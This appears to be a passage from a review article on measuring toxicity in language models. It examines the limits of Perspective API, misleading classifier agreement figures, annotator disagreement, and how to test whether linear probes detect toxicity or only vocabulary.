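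Filtering had a clearer effect on the model's knowledge of the dialect. The unfiltered model already predicted African-American English less well, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. The loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors was almost identical before filtering (3.414 and 3.412), but higher for women afterwards. Filtering raised the loss on text about Hispanic Americans more than for any other ethnic group tested, although it had started lower than the loss on text about European Americans.

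A small rise in loss doesn't rule out serious damage to how a model handles a dialect or group. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a test-time filter that rejects unwanted texts and samples again. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a document of n tokens can rise by at most −(ln ε)/n. If a badly biased filter accepted texts about female actors only once in 100 million times, the loss per token on a 1,000-token document about an actress would rise by no more than 0.018, although the model would almost never write one. Measuring the loss on paired tweets can therefore reveal that a model handles a dialect worse, but can't prove that it doesn't.

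### Abuse without rude words

Reading only the texts that a classifier flagged reveals its false alarms but not the abuse it missed. Perspective missed three-quarters of ToxiGen's hateful statements in the 2024 audit, and studies of political speech have found similar weaknesses. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues concluded in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* that Perspective was inadequate for measuring incivility in news programmes. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, annotators rated segments from 51 transcripts of PBS, MSNBC and Fox News programmes on scales such as polite to rude. Their ratings agreed with Perspective's only 51% of the time. Perspective missed sarcasm and snark, and it overrated the incivility of the PBS and Fox programmes.

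Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores with human labels for political incivility in tweets by members of Congress. Perspective's F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. If it caught half of the uncivil tweets at an F1 of 0.33, about three-quarters of the tweets it flagged would be flagged wrongly.

The F1 score is low partly because incivility was rare, and F1 tends to be low for rare labels. If b is the share of tweets that are uncivil, flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 2b/(1 + b). No threshold did better than 0.33, so b can't have been more than about 20%. Incivility also isn't the same as toxicity. The result is strong evidence against using Perspective to study politicians, but weaker evidence about its accuracy on insults.

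Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins built a benchmark of toxic language that earlier tests had not detected in *Critical Perspectives*, and Perspective did badly on several of its categories. *Beyond Hate* (2026) shows that rude tone and intolerant content can be labelled separately. In a set of memes already labelled for hatefulness, the labels followed intolerant content much more closely than rude tone. But only 35% of the memes expressing political intolerance were labelled hateful, compared with 91% of those expressing religious intolerance. Human labels, like Perspective, can therefore miss some kinds of hostility.

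Steering can look more successful than it is when the classifier misses abuse. Suppose a model writes 60 openly rude attacks and 40 politely worded ones, and the classifier flags 90% of the rude attacks and 25% of the polite ones, for a total of 64. Steering then makes 50 of the rude attacks polite. The classifier now flags 9 of the 10 rude attacks and about 22 of the 90 polite ones, so the total falls by half to about 31, even though the model still writes 100 attacks. Some readers would still count the change in tone as an improvement, and Perspective's definition partly supports this view because it begins with rudeness.

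### High agreement on mostly safe output

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% to 98% agreement between human annotators and an automatic safety classifier, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper studies knowledge editing, which changes selected weights so that a model responds safely to a particular harmful request. Gemini labelled the responses safe or unsafe, and two annotators labelled them independently and settled their differences by discussion.

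The first four columns below give some results for one editing method, with 100 test prompts in each row. The last column gives the agreement a program would reach by calling every response safe.

| Responses | Unsafe according to Gemini | Unsafe according to people | Agreement | Agreement if all called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, before editing | 84 | 88 | 96% | 12% |
| English, edited in English | 7 | 3 | 96% | 97% |
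| Chinese, edited in Chinese | 5 | 3 | 98% | 97% |
| Chinese, edited in English | 3 | 2 | 97% | 98% |

The 96% agreement is impressive before editing, but after editing, a program that never flagged a response would have agreed slightly more often with the human ratings. Before editing, Gemini missed four unsafe English responses and raised no false alarms. After editing, it caught all three unsafe responses but also flagged four safe ones, so more than half of its flags were wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.83 to 0.58 even though the percentage agreement did not change.

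The comparison also doesn't show whether a safe response is useful. After strong editing, several models produced almost nothing but repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification. A person asked only about safety would presumably agree with the classifier that such a response is safe, so even perfect agreement wouldn't reveal that it is useless. The annotators rated only Qwen2-7B, the model whose output had degenerated least. For their main results, the researchers sensibly count repetitive responses as failures along with unsafe ones.

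Other recent agreement figures need similar care. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judgements on 93.25% of 400 examples from a Singaporean benchmark. How good that is depends on how many of the 400 were toxic. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports an agreement of 0.85 between two experts and GPT-4o-mini on 50 responses, but this is an average over toxicity and emotional awareness, so the figure for toxicity alone could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.

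Comparing texts can work better than scoring each one alone. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) studied programs that rewrite toxic sentences politely. Native speakers of nine languages compared each original with its rewrite and said which was more toxic. The researchers then checked two automatic measures against these judgements. The first used only a classifier's score for the rewrite, while the second also used its scores for the original and for a polite version written by a person. The second matched the human judgements better in every language except English. However, it needs a human-written polite version of each text, which researchers don't have when a model freely continues a prompt.

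Researchers can also use human labels to estimate how often a classifier flags toxic texts (TPR) and harmless ones (FPR). Rearranging the earlier formula for the measured toxic fraction m then gives the true toxic share:

p = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a classifier flags 2.5% of texts and catches 80% of the toxic ones, a false positive rate of 1.5% implies that 1.3% of the texts are toxic, while a rate of 2.5% implies that none are. People would have to label thousands of harmless texts to tell those two rates apart reliably. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) examines how often statistical tests that rely on imperfect judges reach the wrong conclusion, and Jigsaw's comments are one of its test sets.

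### Disagreement among raters

All these comparisons use human judgement as the standard, but people often disagree about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.48 among Welbl and colleagues' annotators. Of seven people who rated a continuation about a man killed by a motorbike, three called it non-toxic, two called it toxic and two were unsure.

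The instructions left annotators unsure whether to count quotations of abuse, sarcasm, neutral reports of violence, discriminatory political opinions or rudeness towards Nazis as toxic. Clearer instructions would raise agreement, but partly by deciding such questions for the annotators. Studies also handle these questions differently. Welbl and colleagues told annotators to choose "I'm not sure" when in doubt, and then left those answers out of the averages. In the CausalDetox study, Wang, Chen and colleagues told annotators to follow their first impression.

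Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate any classifier can appear. If 60% of people find a text toxic, at least 40% will disagree with whichever label the classifier gives it. A score of 0.6 would describe the text better, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues want Perspective's successor to report how far people agree. Disagreement affects comparisons between models less. If the same people rate both models' texts in random order, a strict annotator raises both models' average toxicity ratings. Such ratings can show that filtering reduced toxicity, even when the exact amount depends on who rated the texts.

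More raters would make the averages more precise, but rating toxic text can be hard on the raters. In a survey during the Welbl study, 62% of the annotators said at least once that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. The researchers had already limited texts scoring above 0.5 to 30% of the sample for this reason, although people and Perspective disagreed most on these texts after detoxification.

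## Probing experiments with baselines and unfamiliar data

Researchers can check a linear probe by comparing its accuracy with that of simpler classifiers and by testing it on texts unlike those used to fit it. They need these checks because they can't read a model's activations the way they can read a text to check its toxicity score.

Many probes use logistic regression, which turns the activations a into an estimated probability:

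P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

If w is (1.5, 1), b is −1 and a text's activations a are (2, −1), then w·a + b equals 1 and the probability is 73%. A total of zero gives 50%, the usual threshold.

A successful probe might support any of three claims:

- A simple formula can recover the label from the activations.
- The model represents toxicity itself, and not just something that tends to accompany it, such as swearing.
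- The model uses that representation when it writes.

High accuracy on new texts shows only that a probe can recover the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, recommends using probes to show that information is present and to suggest hypotheses, but advises against using probe accuracy to claim that a model uses the information.

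### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well because it has memorized its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. If "cat" was given the verb tag, it counted as a verb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag.

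*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With an extra nonlinear layer, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The more powerful probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags but far better at memorizing random ones, which is a good argument for linear probes. The comparison between layers is more troubling, because the first layer scored 0.6 points higher than the second on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make individual words easier to identify. A small difference in probe accuracy between two sets of activations can therefore have little to do with the property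 being studied.

Control tasks are harder to apply to toxicity. A word recurs in many sentences, but a comment usually appears only once, so no probe could carry a random label over from training to test, and all would score about 50%. Belinkov (2021) also notes in the review *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of whole sentences.

Toxicity probes may have learned a real pattern in the texts that isn't toxicity, which is probably a more serious problem than memorization. In the models of Li and colleagues, each attention head produces 64 numbers. A linear formula with 64 weights and a constant can match every possible labelling of at most 65 texts, and each of their probes had to fit 7,168.

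### Word-count baselines

Suppose half of a dataset's comments are toxic, and 90% of the toxic comments contain a swear word, compared with 10% of the harmless ones. A probe that detects only swearing will be right 90% of the time. It will score about 50% on random labels, so its selectivity is about 40 percentage points. The probe does well on this measure even though all it has learned about toxicity is a list of words.

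A word-count baseline tests whether a probe detects more than wording. The researcher counts the words in each text, fits a classifier to the counts instead of the activations, and compares its accuracy with the probe's. Some versions count n-grams (short sequences of words or characters), and others use TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that appear in most texts. If the baseline's accuracy is 88% and the probe's is 90%, the dataset provides little evidence that the probe detects more than wording.

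Such baselines can change how a strong result should be interpreted. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a probe to choose among four answers that a model had written to the same question. On the 39 test questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. But a selector that used only features such as an answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line chose a right answer 35 times.

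A probe that scores the same as the baseline doesn't necessarily rely on words, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. To find out whether it does, researchers need to test it on texts whose words don't reveal the label.

### Why a probe picks up correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a toxicity probe can rely on swearing even under ideal conditions, when the model represents toxicity clearly. Suppose a model has one activation for toxicity and another for swearing, and the probe is trained on four texts.

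| Text | Toxicity | Swearing | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insult with a swear word | 1 | 1 | Toxic |
| Neutral remark | −1 | −1 | Harmless |
| Vicious insult in clean language | 3 | −1 | Toxic |
| Friendly message with a swear word | −3 | 1 | Harmless |

The toxicity activation alone classifies all four texts correctly, and swearing is equally common in both classes. But the proof concerns classifiers that maximize the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest text. The margin is 1 with toxicity alone and about 1.41 with equal weight on toxicity and swearing, because swearing helps separate the two borderline texts. The fitted probe therefore gives swearing as much weight as toxicity. It labels a new text with −1 for toxicity and 2 for swearing as toxic, because the total is positive.

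The theorem assumes that the concept's own features classify every training text correctly, which is unlikely for toxicity. When those features are imperfect, a probe can come to use correlated ones simply because they improve its accuracy. In the extreme case, a probe can appear to detect toxicity in a model that represents only swearing, if the two usually occur together in the data.

The same fault affects interventions, since shifting the activations against this probe's direction would reduce swearing and toxicity by equal amounts. Kumar and colleagues studied methods that try to erase a concept by removing a probe's direction. In their experiments, the more the concept correlated with the model's main task, the more useful information the erasure removed, until the model was guessing at that task.

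### Tests on harmful requests

The most thorough recent tests of what probes detect use harmful requests, such as a question about making a bomb, rather than toxic comments. Since a harmful request can be polite and an insult may not request anything, the results don't show what toxicity probes detect, but they are a reason for caution about the method.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on the last layer's activations, using ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from one of two other datasets. They then tested the classifiers on held-out prompts from the same datasets and on three unfamiliar datasets.

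| Test prompts | Content | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training collections | Both kinds | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly | Harmless | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0% to 30.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0.4% to 43.4% |

On familiar prompts, a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. A probe's near-perfect accuracy on such prompts is therefore not evidence that it detects anything beyond wording.

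The researchers then used GPT-4o to remove the harmful content from prompts while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different form, the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of it as benign. They had evidently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful prompts. The test was demanding because the rewritten prompts kept the structure of the collections that the probes had learned to flag, but a probe that detected harm would have passed it.

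The models may still have represented harm despite this failure. The training data contrasted harmful questions with everyday instructions, which differ in phrasing, subject and vocabulary as well as harmfulness, and nothing in the data indicated which difference mattered. Fitting a probe to better-matched prompts might yield a different direction in the same activations.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took such prompts from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. For example, XSTest pairs a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) with one about how to kill a person. Tsatsos fitted probes to all but one group of prompts and tested them on the remaining group, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognizing that group's alarming words. The baseline was the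 best of several text-only classifiers, one that counted sequences of three to five characters.

Tsatsos then fitted probes to all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, whose prompts came from other authors. OR-Bench contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

| Model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
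| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | Not reported |

On XSTest, the probes clearly detected something that the text-only classifiers missed. On OR-Bench, most of that advantage disappeared for Llama and Qwen2.5-14B, and all four probes often flagged harmless prompts that looked harmful. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, which came from OR-Bench's own moderation process. The same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a researcher who used only those as harmless examples would have concluded that false positives were rare.

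The study also helps to explain the near-zero accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench. Those collections contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy is the share that the probe catches. If all of the probe's scores are lower on unfamiliar data, most harmful prompts can fall below the threshold even when they still rank above harmless ones. Something like this happened on OR-Bench, where a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones, although every AUROC was well above 0.5. The results of Wang, Wei and colleagues show that their probes were useless as filters on new data, but not how well the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

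### Tests on toxicity itself

There is much less evidence of this kind for toxicity. Lee and Kondor (2026) provide one direct comparison in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They fitted probes to one language model and transferred them to two others without new labels. Their word-based classifier used TF-IDF on single words and word pairs. The table gives AUROC, and the toxic texts appear to come from ToxicChat, a collection of messages people sent to a chatbot.

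| Property | Word counts | Probe transferred to Qwen-3B | Probe transferred to Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Attempts to bypass a model's safeguards | 0.981 | 0.932 | 0.669 |

For toxicity, the word counts ranked 9.7% of pairs in the wrong order, while the two probes misranked 4.8% and 7.4%. The activations therefore contain information that helps identify toxic messages beyond single words and word pairs. The probes may have done even better before the transfer, which can lose information. But word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.903, so a toxicity probe could reach 0.9 by detecting only vocabulary. The baseline also used labelled texts from the dataset it was tested on, so the comparison doesn't show how either classifier would handle unfamiliar kinds of abuse.

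Results on other subjects support the view that probes can detect more than words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify which capabilities a request calls for. On the main test, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for word counts. On 220 requests with misleading words, the probe's accuracy fell to 60.5% and that of word counts to 38.6%. Two stronger text-based classifiers did no better than word counts on these requests. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that word statistics did significantly worse than a probe on conversations from outside the training set.

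The source of the labels also affects what a probe's score means. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), a model continued toxic prompts from Civil Comments, and an automatic toxicity classifier labelled each continuation for the probe. Even a perfect score would show only that the activations predict the classifier's decisions. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless mentions of gay people, reproducing that mistake raises the probe's score.

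Matched sentences would make a better test of recognition. HateCheck, a set of test sentences from Röttger and colleagues, contains suitable examples because it uses hostile words in negations and objections as well as attacks. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary comments and test whether it distinguishes a statement that a group deserves to die from one that no member of the group does. Perspective's identity-attack score misclassified almost all such negations, so the test would also show whether a model's activations contain information that the usual scorer lacked.

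### From reading a feature to using it

Even a probe that detected toxicity perfectly might rely on information that the model never uses. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, and that the probe's success doesn't show how the model makes predictions. In an experiment described in the review, Belinkov and two colleagues trained models on data where a particular property never varied. Knowing the property couldn't have helped the models with their task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

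One way to test for use is to remove the information and observe the effect. In *amnesic probing*, the researcher subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

a′ = a − ((w·a) / (w·w)) w

If w is (1, 0) and a is (3, 4), the new activations are (0, 4), and the probe can no longer distinguish this text from any other. If the model then writes differently, the removed direction mattered, but the concept itself may not have, because the results of Kumar and colleagues imply that the subtraction can also remove correlated features. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour doesn't prove the direction was irrelevant, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

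Steering tests a direction in a similar way, by adding to it instead of removing it. In Kirin's study, being able to predict whether a model would answer correctly did not make it possible to improve its answers. A probe on a model with 2.6 billion weights predicted whether the model would get a logic question right from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.758. Kirin then tried to improve the answers by steering, using seven ways of choosing a direction. These included the weights of a different probe from earlier work on the same model, the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, and three small trained add-ons. The outputs changed, but none of the seven methods consistently produced more right answers. One of the add-ons had raised the model's success during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction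 of the same size.

These tests were small, and correctness may be unusually hard to steer. Shifting activations can't easily supply a missing step in a proof, but it might well change the tone of a text, which is a large part of toxicity. The study is a reason to test whether probe directions give control, but it is only weak evidence that toxicity directions fail to do so.

Another reason why a good direction for reading may be a poor one for steering is geometric. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each base model and in a version of it trained further on another model's reasoning. The two directions were 30 to 35 degrees apart, yet a probe fitted to the base model worked almost equally well on the further-trained version, with changes in AUROC between −0.011 and 0.010. Steering may be more sensitive to this angle, because a shift of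 10 units at 30 degrees to the intended direction moves the activations 8.7 units along it and 5 units sideways, which may disturb something unrelated.

In other cases, probe directions do change behaviour. Barez and colleagues trace the first demonstration to 2018. For toxicity, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained a probe on GPT-2 that reached 94% accuracy on held-out texts, then used its direction to find the weights whose contributions were most closely aligned with it. This connects the toxicity label to particular parts of the model that promote toxic text, which the probe's accuracy alone could not do.

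Li and colleagues greatly reduced toxicity scores by shifting activations at the heads with the most accurate probes, which is also evidence of influence. This doesn't show that the directions represent toxicity specifically, because the comparison covered prompting, further training and labelled training data but not a random shift of the same size. A random shift that damaged the text equally would show how much of the drop came from the damage. In the CausalDetox study, heads chosen by another criterion gave lower toxicity than those with the most accurate probes in all 12 comparisons, which suggests that probe accuracy is an imperfect guide to where steering will work.

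### What a one-point gain could mean

Li and colleagues concluded that toxic data helps a model build the concept of toxicity, because probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one. Their probing experiment meets some of the standards that Barez and colleagues propose. The probes were linear, covered every layer, and used human labels. Li and colleagues describe only a single random split of ToxiGen's texts, with no control task, word-count baseline or test on a second dataset.

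A gain of one point is small enough to come from vocabulary. About 1.8% of ToxiGen's statements contain a swear word or slur, which would be 32 of the 1,792 test texts. If the clean model's probes guessed at random on those 32 and the other model's probes classified them all correctly, average accuracy would rise by 0.9 points, which is within the reported interval of 0.67 to 1.18. The assumption is extreme, and the human-rated test texts may contain a different share of such words. But training on 4chan posts certainly exposes a model to more slurs, and to more coded expressions that no list of swear words includes.

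The researchers also found that more toxic words lay close to the 25% model's toxicity direction. This evidence is inconclusive because a direction that mostly detected toxic words would produce the same result.

A word-count baseline would help less here than elsewhere. It uses the text, not the activations, so it gives the same figure for both models and can't explain a difference between them. It could still identify texts on which to compare the probes. If the 25% model's probes kept their advantage on statements the word-count classifier got wrong, vocabulary would be a less likely explanation. If the advantage came entirely from statements with rare or coded words, the model would have learned those words from the forum text, and perhaps nothing more general.

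The way the researchers split the data may also have affected the results. Kirin reports that a random split inflated results in an earlier study because items from the same source ended up in both the training and test sets. GPT-3 wrote ToxiGen's statements from series of similar examples, so a random split may have put very similar statements in both sets. This would have helped both models' probes, but perhaps not equally. Holding out all the statements about one group, as Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt, would reduce the problem. Repeating this for each of the 13 groups would also show whether the probes had learned something general about hostility or a separate set of stereotypes for each group.

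The SLUNG study had better controls, including repeated training runs and the low-risk baseline. But it compared only models, and it used the same news comments to fit and test the probes for all of them. Toxic comments on news sites often contain openly rude words, so the probes may have relied on those. Applying the fitted probes to ToxiGen without refitting them would test this with little extra work, because few of ToxiGen's statements contain such words. The comparison should use AUROC, since a threshold chosen on news comments may be far too high for politely worded abuse.
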